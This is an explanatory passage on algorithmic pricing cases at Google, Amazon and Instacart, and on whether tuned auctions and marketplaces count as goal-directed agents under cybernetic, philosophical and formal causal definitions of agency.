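| Auction | Rival's offer | With a fixed 20% cut | With a varied cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.20 | AdX offers $8.00 and loses | AdX takes 15%, offers $8.50 and wins |
| Second | $5.00 | AdX offers $8.00 and wins | AdX takes 25%, offers $7.50 and wins |

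Google earns $2 with the fixed cut and $4 with the varied cut. Varying the cut also reduces the website's total from $16.20 to $16.00, and the rival exchange loses its only sale. The average cut is still 20 per cent, so, as with Uber's fares, someone who checked only the average would not notice the change.

The model in this case used a competitor's bid as its signal, and software applied the result to each auction within moments. People at Google designed the model, and according to one company document, its purpose was to "exploit the last look advantage". The court found that it helped AdX win more auctions and took business from rivals that could not see the other bids. Unlike the allegations against Amazon, this is a judge's finding after a three-week trial, although the court drew much of its account of the mechanism from the government's expert witness.

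Google also adjusted bids on behalf of its customers. From 2017, in a project called Poirot, its bidding software for large advertisers lowered their bids on rival exchanges. Under the first version, those advertisers spent on average 9 per cent more on AdX and 10 per cent less elsewhere. By late 2018, a second version was lowering some of these bids by as much as 90 per cent.

Google agreed to give up Last Look in 2019, when it was under pressure from websites and some of its staff worried about regulators. At the same time, it stopped websites from setting higher minimum prices for AdX than for other exchanges, as many had been doing to reduce their reliance on Google.

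### Project Nessie

Amazon runs a marketplace for other sellers, but it also sells goods itself and sets their prices. Its software normally copied other shops' price increases and cuts, according to the law firm BCLP. Project Nessie was an exception. The following account comes from the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), and Amazon disputes it.

In the early 2010s Amazon tested whether other shops' software was following its prices, and found that they often matched an increase. Amazon's Nessie software then predicted, for each product, how likely the cheapest rival was to follow an increase, and raised the price where the chance was high enough. If the rival followed, Amazon kept the higher price. Amazon considered the risk worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20 per cent of the time. Such a low threshold can make sense because a successful increase earns more for as long as it lasts, which can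 outweigh the sales briefly lost when other increases fail.

Suppose Amazon sells 100 kettles a day at $20 each, and each costs it $15. It takes in $2,000 and makes $500. If it raises the price to $22, a rival follows, and sales fall to 90, it takes in $1,980 but makes $630. An operator judging the price rise by revenue would drop it. According to the FTC, Nessie had a similar effect in 2015, reducing Amazon's revenue but adding $363 million to its profit.

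According to the FTC, Amazon estimated that Nessie generated more than $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018 alone, customers spent nearly $194 million on more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set. The FTC argues that shoppers lost more than Amazon gained, because they also paid higher prices at other stores that followed Amazon's increases.

People decided when and how widely to run Nessie. Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, pausing it for the Christmas season and Prime Day, when the press and shoppers were paying more attention. In January 2017 Amazon ran it on twice as many products as before the holidays to recover the profit it had missed. Later that year Amazon expanded it again to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit, much as Google used pricing launches when it was behind on revenue.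 The FTC alleges that regulatory scrutiny led to the 2019 pause, and that in January 2022 the head of Amazon's stores business asked about bringing back "our old friend Nessie".

Amazon gave Fortune a different account (Ivanova, 2023, *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos's urging*). Its spokesman Tim Doyle said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices so low that they were unsustainable. He said it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago. On both accounts, Amazon built software to stop its prices from following rivals' prices down. The accounts differ on whether those prices were already profitable, as the FTC says they were, and Amazon's internal records should be able to settle that at trial.

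The judge, John Chun, let the main federal claims go ahead in 2024. In March 2025 he dismissed claims by New Jersey and Pennsylvania that Nessie broke their consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *Amazon wins narrowing of US state claims over 'Project Nessie' pricing algorithms* (2025). Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the two sides responded to each other's last big pretrial requests on November 25. Replies are due on December 23, and a trial without a jury is set for March 29, 2027. The trial date may change. The parties disagree over whether to keep it because a California judge has called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

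The trial will also cover a setting that affects the marketplace's other sellers more directly. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box, the part of a product page through which most purchases go, if it finds the product cheaper on another site. This would give sellers a reason to raise their prices on other sites to keep their place in the Buy Box. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust.

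### Instacart's price tests

Instacart delivers groceries from supermarkets, and its software let those supermarkets test prices on its app. The tests showed different customers different prices for the same product in the same shop, whereas the Airbnb experiment gave each home one fee at a time.

Outsiders found the tests by comparing the prices that different people saw. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, and Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning policy group, published a study in which 437 volunteers put the same items in their Instacart baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. This is good evidence that prices differed between customers, but it doesn't show which sales figures the supermarkets then compared, or how many of the prices they kept.

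Instacart said that a small number of retailers had chosen to run the tests, that it assigned prices at random, and that it did not use personal data to set them. By this account, the retailers approved the prices and Instacart provided the means to test them, in order to learn how much sales fall when a price rises. Random assignment meant that two neighbours could pay different prices for the same eggs without being able to find out why. Later that month, after criticism from customers and politicians, Instacart ended the tests for all retailers.

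## Does feedback make a marketplace goal-directed?

Google adopted a price increase because a trial of it had brought in more revenue, so the result of an earlier price helped determine a later one. This is feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives an influential account of purpose, which treats a certain kind of feedback as the mark of a machine that has a goal. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this account grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one.

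### Clocks, guns and torpedoes

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow describe an object by what affects it and what changes it produces in its surroundings, ignoring how it works inside. They call its behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.

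Many machines fail this test. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands do not move towards a final state. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A homing torpedo passes the test because steering towards its target is part of how it works.

A homing torpedo steers toward a ship by negative feedback. If it points to the left of the ship, the sound or other signal from the ship turns it to the right, and the size of the remaining error controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such behaviour teleological, from the Greek word for an end or goal. They contrast it with a snake's strike at a frog, which is purposeful but too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way. They also distinguish feedback without prediction, as when an amoeba follows whatever attracts it, from feedback with prediction, as when a cat runs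 to where the mouse is going to be.

A second-price auction with a published reserve belongs with the clock and the gun, because it has no final state to reach. An ascending auction is closer to the torpedo. Its price rises while bidders want more than is on sale and stops when they no longer do, so excess demand controls the price. On the 1943 account, its goal would be to bring demand down to supply, whatever the seller earns. In Cramton and Schwartz's example, two bidders immediately settle for one item each at a price of zero, so the auction reaches that goal at the start.

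Whether a tuned marketplace is controlled by feedback, as the torpedo is, depends on what one counts as part of the marketplace. Rosenblueth and colleagues start from an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and let the observer choose it. If the object is only the software that ranks ads and calculates prices, new settings come from outside, as when somebody resets a clock. If it also includes the experiments and the people who approve changes, the results of trading return as inputs and form a feedback loop.

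Whether people or software close the loop doesn't affect the classification. In their later paper *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*). They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls replaced the driver. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that Yahoo's staff decided when to apply new reserves, while an algorithm like the one Feng and colleagues designed would adjust them automatically. The simplest tuning loops resemble the amoeba because they move towards whatever has just earned more. Amazon's Nessie, as the FTC describes it, was more like the cat because, before raising a price, it predicted whether a rival would follow.

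### Holding a target and climbing to a maximum

A thermostat needs only one temperature reading, because whether the reading is above or below the target determines whether to heat or cool. The bidding software that keeps Google's advertisers to a set cost per sale works the same way.

Revenue tuning has no such target. In the auction with two bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1, a reserve of 0.3 earns 0.387 on average. The operator can't tell from that figure alone that it could earn 0.417, or whether to raise or lower the reserve to get there. It has to try a second reserve and compare the revenue.

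The comparison gives the slope of the revenue curve, which can serve the same purpose as the thermostat's error. For this auction, the slope at a reserve of r is 2r(1 − 2r).

| Reserve | Average revenue | Slope | Direction that raises revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | any increase |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | +0.25 | up |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | −0.75 | down |

The slope is positive for reserves between 0 and 0.5, which pushes the reserve up, and negative above 0.5, which pushes it back down. One could therefore describe revenue tuning as negative feedback with a target of zero slope. The operator knows this target in advance, but not which reserve will meet it.

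This description is not quite right, because the slope is also zero at a reserve of 0, where revenue is lower than at any nearby reserve. A machine that only had to bring the slope to zero could stop there. But software that starts at 0.01 and moves the reserve by half the slope goes to about 0.02, then 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.24, 0.36, 0.46 and 0.50. At first each step is nearly twice as large as the one before. That is positive feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside because it adds to a signal instead of correcting it. The movement becomes negative feedback only near the revenue peak.

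The definition in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" seems too strict, because read strictly it leaves out most revenue tuning. The paper describes control by the margin of error in relation to "a relatively specific goal", with signals coming from the goal. A torpedo can follow the sound a ship gives off, but no signal comes from the best reserve price until somebody has tried it or one close to it. Still, the tuning software finds the best reserve, 0.5 in this example, from either side and returns to it if something moves the reserve away, and this ability to correct errors is what made the torpedo interesting.

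Still, a thermostat is given its target temperature, while a marketplace operator has to experiment to find the best reserve. Suppose bidders' values spread out to between 0 and 1.2. An operator that leaves the reserve at 0.5 now earns 0.493 per auction instead of 0.417. Revenue is the only number it watches, and the increase doesn't reveal that the best reserve is now 0.6, which would earn 0.500. To find this out, the operator has to keep trying other reserves, most of which will earn less.

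Companies can combine the two methods. Google gave its managers a target of 20 per cent growth in search ad revenue, against which they could measure any shortfall, and ran experiments on prices to look for changes that would earn more.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 account was too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that the account's definition of behaviour covers even a motionless object if the things around it move. On this definition, Alaska's published minimum bid for a parcel would "behave" whenever land prices changed, even though the bid itself stayed the same. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper.

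Later philosophers still discuss his more serious examples, which Tugby reviews in *Teleology*. In one, a gust of wind pushes a pendulum aside, and it swings back and forth until it hangs straight down again. It seems to restore a final state after a disturbance, as a thermostat does, but few people would say that it has a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to count very simple systems as purposeful, including a magnetic compass, and held that purposefulness comes in degrees. The wider the range of disturbances a system can overcome, the more goal-directed it is.

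The philosopher Ernest Nagel preferred not to count the pendulum as goal-directed, because the laws of motion alone fix its pull towards the bottom at each position. His example of a goal-directed system was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and cut its supply of steam. The connection that corrects the speed exists only because somebody built it. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed.

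A tuning loop passes Nagel's test because its corrections depend on how its parts are connected. If the operator stops measuring revenue, a reserve of 0.9 can stay in place through a thousand piano sales, however little they bring in. But Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that the test doesn't work. A marble has no goal, yet its return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on how the parts fit together, since it happens only while the bowl is in one piece. He also describes pendulums complicated by a rubber string, a magnet under the weight and even a link to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and these still have no goal.

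Bedau suggests that the missing element is benefit. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and the governor is good for the people who use the engine. The marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system when somebody uses them to check whether a surface is steady. If he is right, a company's revenue tuning is goal-directed partly because more revenue is good for the company or its owners. Feedback alone could then never settle whether a system is goal-directed, since nobody can tell who benefits by looking only at the loop. Benefit isn't enough either, because the dealer gains from a well-chosen reserve price that never adjusts, so it works better as an addition to feedback than as a replacement.

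Taylor's other objection is that a search can be directed at a goal that does not exist. Scientists may spend years looking for a chemical element that turns out not to exist, and no signal can come from a nonexistent element. Revenue tuning is often in the same position, because an operator already using the best reserve price may keep testing others in search of one that earns more.

If the search fails, what makes one result rather than another its goal? Tugby's example is his baby son crying at night while both parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and what happened next doesn't show which. Some defenders of the feedback account answer that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, such as the dial position on a thermostat. Tugby doubts that a dial represents anything to a thermostat, since representation seems to require a mind.

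In a tuning loop, the objective metric is an unusually clear equivalent of the dial. In the florists' auction, one operator judges changes by revenue per search and another by revenue per click. Even if every change they try fails, we can tell what each was looking for from the metric in their test plans. But the metric is there because people chose it and wrote it down. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and here he seems to have been right about how we find the goal.

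Rosenblueth and Wiener also argued that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's intention, as when a complicated weapon reliably pursues targets that nobody meant it to attack. The booking site in the seaside town, whose test made a higher fee look disastrous, shows how this could happen in a marketplace. A loop built on such tests would keep returning to a fee below the most profitable one, although the company set it up to find the most profitable. Anyone who watched the loop for long enough could predict that it would return to that fee, even though no one at the company would have chosen it.

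### The price system as feedback

An ordinary market corrects shortages without an operator. In the town with the new hospital, a shortage of flats raises rents, and the higher rents lead to changes that end the shortage.

Feedback has a precise definition in engineering, and the historian Mayr, who traced its history, wrote that some economic behaviour shows the "same cyclic structure of cause and effect". Another historian, David Wootton, whom Heller quotes in *Wootton, Mayr, David Hume, Adam Smith on Feedback Machines and Social Science*, goes further and says that Adam Smith's conception of the market depends on the concept of a feedback mechanism. Smith thought that the price of a good tends towards its natural price, roughly what it costs to bring the good to market at normal wages and profits. If chairs sell for much more than that, more people make chairs and the price falls. If they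 sell for less, some makers stop and the price rises.

According to *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015), the biologist Garrett Hardin drew Smith's theory as a feedback diagram in 1959, beside a similar one for natural selection. Hardin stressed how wasteful the process is. Sellers who ask too much or too little go bankrupt, which is how the rest find out the right price.

*Anticausal Analysis of Feedback Amplifiers* (1977) describes Smith's economy as a "much more diffuse feedback system" than a furnace control or a steam governor. The description is fair, because a thermostat has an identifiable sensor, dial and switch, while nobody in the town counts the missing flats or has a figure for how many flats there should be.

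The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how the correction could happen anyway. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he wrote that a market adjusts by negative feedback because people respond to differences between the results they expected and the results they got. Suppose the builder expected to let all his flats by spring. If half are still empty in June, he lowers the rent and doesn't start another block. He is responding to an error in his own plans, as each landlord and nurse does, and none of them is trying to bring the town's housing into balance.

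Historians disagree about how much Hayek owed to cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Wiener founded. Oliva argues that it gave Hayek part of the answer to a question he had asked in 1937, how many people's separate plans come to fit together. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, examines Hayek's references to cybernetics and concludes that it did not significantly shape his economics. Hayek already had a complete explanation of how markets coordinate people. He used feedback mainly in his argument against social justice, to support the claim that a market can only adjust by disappointing some people. If Lewis is right, even Hayek, the economist best known for comparing the price system to a goal-seeking machine, could explain it without that comparison.

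Wiener himself ridiculed the idea that free markets regulate themselves, and pointed to the cycles of boom and failure. The town could easily have such a cycle. Several builders see the same high rents without knowing about each other, and three years later half the new flats are empty. Rosenblueth and colleagues had described the same fault in machines. A machine that responds too strongly to an error overshoots, corrects even harder and swings further each time. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, part of the brain, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. But a patient who spills the water was still trying to drink it, so booms and slumps, which show that a market can miss its balance by a long way, don't settle whether balance was its goal.

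It is hard to exclude the price system under the 1943 definition, because the shortage is an error and controls what happens next. Bedau's extra condition doesn't exclude it, because the end of a housing shortage is good for the nurses. Nagel's doesn't either, because a law that froze rents would disconnect the price from the shortage. If we accept that markets have goals, the price system is no longer an example of an aggregate, whose members' actions add up to a result that the collection doesn't aim at. To keep the distinction between aggregates and goal-directed systems, we have to require that something in the system holds the target, as the dial does in a thermostat.

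### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum shows that a marketplace can meet this requirement without anyone tuning it. It is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs programs for its users. The computers add transactions to the record in batches called blocks, and space in a block is limited. The rules measure a transaction's use of that space in units of gas, and set a target for each block at half the maximum. Since August 2021, every transaction has had to pay at least a base fee per unit of gas, which works as a reserve price. After each block, every computer on the network calculates the next base fee with the same formula:

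new fee = old fee × [1 + (gas used − target) ÷ (8 × target)]

If the fee is 10 and a block uses twice the target, the next fee is 11.25. After an empty block it is 8.75, and after a block exactly on target it stays at 10.

The 8 in the formula keeps the fee from overshooting unless users are very sensitive to it. Suppose the fee is 1 per cent above the level that would bring use to the target. If each extra 1 per cent on the fee cuts use by 1 per cent, blocks come in 1 per cent under target and the fee falls by an eighth of 1 per cent, so the error shrinks by about an eighth with each block. If each extra 1 per cent cut use by 16 per cent, the fee would fall by 2 per cent and end up 1 per cent too low, then rise to 1 per cent too high, and keep alternating. If users were even more sensitive, the swings would grow until blocks were completely full or empty.

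The formula does not hold average use exactly at the target its designers chose. A full block followed by an empty one uses the target amount on average, but the fee goes from 10 to 11.25 and then to about 9.84. If this pattern continued, the fee would keep falling until blocks were on average slightly fuller than the target. As with the booking site, the system's behaviour differs from what its designers intended, though here the difference is small and anyone can calculate it.

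The network destroys the base fee, so no operator collects it. Users can add a tip, which goes to whoever assembled the block. Destroying the fee makes the remaining coins scarcer, which may help the people who hold them, but the formula adjusts the fee only according to how full the last block was. So the base fee is as clearly goal-directed on the 1943 account as a thermostat is, and its goal is not revenue.

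It also doesn't fit neatly into either type of marketplace. The rules are as fixed as Alaska's while the market runs, but the reserve price changes in response to results, which it never does in a fixed auction. No operator runs experiments and changes the formula when it earns too little. The original surge pricing worked similarly and also followed a set formula. Whether people keep changing the rules is therefore a separate question from whether the marketplace corrects itself towards a target.

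### What feedback leaves out

A system with feedback tends towards some result and returns to it after certain kinds of disturbance. If the system also contains the target or metric, there is good reason to call it goal-directed, at least in the modest sense in which a thermostat is. Ethereum's base fee qualifies. A tuned marketplace also qualifies if its experiments count as part of it and if goal-directedness can mean moving towards a maximum as well as keeping to a target. The price system qualifies only on the looser view that feedback is enough. A second-price auction with a fixed reserve doesn't qualify on either view.

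Feedback does not show whose goal a marketplace pursues. Ethereum's base fee formula would work the same way if a company collected the money, and Google's pricing experiments would look the same from outside if a charity had received the revenue. Feedback also does not show that a system has any view of its situation, which an agent in the everyday sense needs. If users left Ethereum for a rival network, the formula could only keep cutting the fee after every block that fell short of the target.

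When Google's staff saw that advertisers could escape higher format prices, they designed the randomised auction, whereas a loop that only adjusted format prices would have kept adjusting them.

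## Would the marketplace act differently if its world or its objective changed?

We can test whether someone chose a number for a reason by changing the reason and seeing whether the number changes. Two piano dealers might both set a reserve of 0.5, one because it earns the most and the other because he copied it from a rival's advertisement. Their reserves look identical until something changes. If people start paying twice as much for pianos, the first dealer will pick another number when he hears about it, while the second will keep 0.5.

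In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a formal definition that could be used to detect goal-directed software. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

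### Variables and the mechanisms that set them

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the opposite side one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time.

An ordinary causal graph of the mouse example has three nodes, for the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from the choice to the position and from the position to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a node for the mechanism that sets each variable. These mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and how often the cheese lies on the right.

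In most physical systems, one mechanism doesn't depend on another, but a mouse's decision rule can depend on other mechanisms. If somebody starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse can learn from repeated trials, its rule changes from "go right" to "go left". The rule also changes if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. So arrows run to the mouse's rule from the mechanisms for the cheese's location and the mouse's sliding. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial changes a variable but not the mechanisms.

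The test for agents has four steps:

1. List the variables, and give each one a second node for its mechanism.
2. For every pair of nodes, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the node you varied to the node that changed.
3. Look at each arrow between two mechanisms. Label it terminal if the response survives when you stop the variable at the arrow's tail from affecting anything, and disappears when you do the same to the variable at its head.
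4. If a terminal arrow points at a variable's mechanism, that variable is a decision, and the variable at the arrow's tail is its goal. Decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese is terminal. The cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so it has no further effects to cut off. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese would give it no reason to change its rule. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position had no effect on getting the cheese. So the cheese is the goal, and the mouse's position matters only as a means of getting it.

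### The test on two auctions

The auction with two bidders also needs three variables: the reserve, the result of the sale, and the score, which is revenue. The reserve affects the result, which affects the score. The mechanism for the result covers what bidders are willing to pay and how the software applies the reserve. The mechanism for the score is the choice of metric. The mechanism for the reserve is a number somebody typed in for the fixed auction and the cycle of tests for the tuned auction.

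Both auctions start with values between 0 and 1 and a reserve of 0.5. The table gives each auction's final setting after a change.

| Change | Fixed auction | Tuned auction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, earning 0.417 | 0.5, earning 0.417 |
| Bidders' values run from 0 to 2 | 0.5, earning 0.75 | 1, earning 0.833 |
| The metric becomes the number of sales | 0.5, selling 75% of items | 0, selling 100% of items |
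| The software treats the setting as a discount from 0.8 | 0.5, earning 0.387 | 0.3, earning 0.417 |
| Testing stops, then values run from 0 to 2 | 0.5, earning 0.75 | 0.5, earning 0.75 |

When values double, the tuned auction tries a reserve of 0.6, which earns 0.775 against 0.75 at the current reserve, and keeps raising it until a reserve of 1.1 earns less than a reserve of 1. When only the metric changes, to the number of sales, every cut in the reserve counts as an improvement until it reaches 0, because an item sells with probability 1 − r² at reserve r.

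The discount is the closest match to the definition because it reverses the setting's effect. After a faulty update, a setting of 0.5 produces a reserve of 0.3, and raising the setting lowers the reserve. A tuning loop that tests changes in both directions finds that a setting of 0.6 earns less and 0.4 earns more. It then lowers the setting to 0.3, which restores the reserve to 0.5.

In the tuned auction's graph, arrows run from what bidders will pay and from the choice of metric to the process that sets the reserve. The arrow from the metric is terminal. If the software stopped applying reserves, every reserve would earn 0.333 and sell every item, so changing the metric would give no reason to change the reserve. The arrow from what bidders will pay is not terminal, because it would disappear if every sale got the same score. The reserve is therefore a decision whose goal is the score. The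 fixed auction's graph has the same arrows between variables but none between mechanisms, so the fixed auction contains no agent.

In a real tuning loop, the reserve price would drift even if every reserve earned the same, because chance would make some look better in tests. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an agent always picks the same option among equally good ones.

They draw a similar graph for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward each time. In a graph with separate nodes for each round, each round's rule for choosing depends on the previous round's choice and reward. If you leave out the rounds and merge the mechanisms, an arrow runs directly from the mechanism for the reward to the rule for choosing. A platform that tries reserve prices of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 is running a bandit algorithm with eleven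 options.

Once testing stops, those arrows disappear and the tuned auction becomes a fixed one. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy generally isn't an agent, because it doesn't change when the effects of its actions change.

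### The thermostat and the people who made it

Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room. At 17 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 switches the machine on and leaves it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooling machine would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

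Ethereum's base fee fails for the same reason as the thermostat. If a higher fee somehow filled blocks instead of emptying them, the formula would still raise the fee after every full block and make the problem worse. Under the 1943 feedback account, the thermostat, the base fee and the homing torpedo are goal-directed because they correct errors. Under the causal definition, a system must also adapt when its usual correction starts to have the opposite effect. The tuned auction does this because it finds out by trial which direction of adjustment improves the result.

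A fixed auction passes the test if we include its designers. The dealer would have typed 1 instead of 0.5 if he had known that values ran from 0 to 2. The FCC's auction software accepted coded bids for as long as its rules allowed them, but the agency eventually changed the rules. So the difference between fixed and tuned auctions depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It may also look like a loophole, because any clock or can opener passes once we include the people who would have designed it differently.

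The definition leaves out how quickly a system adapts, which matters a great deal in practice. Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism once all learning has settled, which strictly requires infinitely many trials. A platform that runs 20,000 auctions a day and spends one day on each test could move from 0.5 to 1 in about a week, though the gain from the last step is so small that a one-day test would miss it about a quarter of the time. Alaska's land sale, with 152 parcels a year, would take more than 130 years to hold as many auctions as one of those tests.

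A system can also adapt without new tests if it has a model of what causes revenue to change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent that chooses well under a large enough range of changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model. Their proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the causes in the model. This fits a reserve price if people bid truthfully, but not if they shade their bids to bring the reserve down. A simple tuning loop has no causal model, so it runs new tests when the market changes and earns less than it could until they are finished.

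### What a tuning loop can't respond to

The tuned auction passes the test only for changes it can respond to by adjusting its reserve price. Suppose the two bidders, whose values again lie between 0 and 1, agree that only the one who values the item more will bid. The winner then always pays the reserve, and average revenue at a reserve of 0.5 falls from 0.417 to 0.375. The tuning loop would raise the reserve to about 0.58, which now earns the most, at 0.385, and recovers about a quarter of the loss. It could not make collusion harder by changing what bidders can see or type, as the FCC did.

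A loop also does not respond to anything its metric leaves out. Compared with no reserve, a reserve of 0.5 halves the bidders' average gain. If a charity compensated the bidders in full, or if their losses hurt them twice as much, a loop scored on revenue would still choose 0.5 as long as the bids stayed the same. The loop therefore harms bidders without aiming to. Kenton and colleagues propose using the test this way, to distinguish incidental effects from those a system is trying to produce.

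The same test can reveal an aim that designers meant to exclude. A service that recommends articles or videos might nudge users towards extreme views, because extreme users click more predictably. Earlier researchers proposed scoring such a service on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build the model from past clicks, it already reflects how recommendations change people. The service would then recommend different things if people became easier or harder to sway. Yahoo's reserve prices could have worked similarly if the company had kept recalculating them from advertisers' latest bids.

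Some definitions of an agent require more than this kind of adaptation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent needs a "policy generator", a part that produces new ways of acting to reach its goals. The paper excludes programs that keep a group of servers in a specified state, because their policy is fixed in advance. Neither auction would qualify, since even the tuned one changes its reserve price but never its procedure. The Google staff would qualify, because they invented the randomised auction when format prices proved too easy to escape.

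*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based partly on American case law, that grades AI systems on several dimensions of intent. A fixed auction would get the lowest grade for purpose because it has no representation of a goal. The tuned auction might get a higher grade for purpose because it contains a metric, but it would get a low grade for foresight because it predicts nothing before it tries a new reserve price. Amazon's Nessie, as the FTC describes it, would get a higher grade for foresight.

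### Other formal accounts

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimising system, according to *Defining optimization*, a web page by a research group looking for one. The competing definitions lead to different conclusions about the two auctions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system reacts to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes the system pursues it with some skill. Starting from even odds between the two kinds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate which better explains the observed behaviour. In the general method, shorter descriptions start with better odds. They tested a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by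 more than 900 to 1, and when it ran in circles, they overwhelmingly favoured a device.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the target". The fixed auction is a device, since no description is simpler than "always 0.5". The tuned auction is also borderline, because "try a step and keep it if revenue rises" is hardly longer than "earn as much as possible".

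The method gives a stranger answer when there are many settings. Suppose Yahoo had set 438,632 keywords at their calculated reserves and then left them unchanged. A device description would have to list every number. For an observer who knew what advertisers would pay, "earn the most from each keyword" would be a far shorter description, so the frozen list would look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar result for a go-playing program, which is easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its many numerical weights. Kenton and colleagues object that the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it can mistake a lucky rock for an agent. They also note that it works poorly for systems with only a few possible behaviours, because every description of them is short.

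Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks for a tendency to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end points, even if something disturbs the system. His example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer. Similarly, if somebody changes the tuned auction's reserve to 0.2 or 0.8, it goes back to 0.5. A fixed reserve stays at whatever value somebody changes it to, like a satellite that stays in its new orbit after a push.

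The tuned auction can recover only from a limited range of starting reserves. If somebody sets the reserve at 1.5 when no bidder values the item above 1, reserves of 1.4 and 1.6 also earn nothing, so small tests can't show which way to move it. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a different end point. Changing the tuned auction's objective from revenue to the number of sales does so, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. But he doesn't try to say which part of a system does the optimising, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

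In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Their model of a goal-seeker makes better choices more likely, and a parameter sets its competence anywhere from random to perfect. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting model gives to the actual choices, minus the same figure for random guessing. If a mouse has two options and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

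If values always run from 0 to 1, both auctions set a reserve of 0.5 and get the same score. To tell them apart, suppose that values are equally likely to run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2, that the only possible reserves are 0.5 and 1, and that the tuned auction has had time to adjust in each case.

| | Score for revenue | Score for number of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned auction (0.5 or 1, depending on values) | 0.69 | 0.15 |
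| Fixed auction (always 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.69 |

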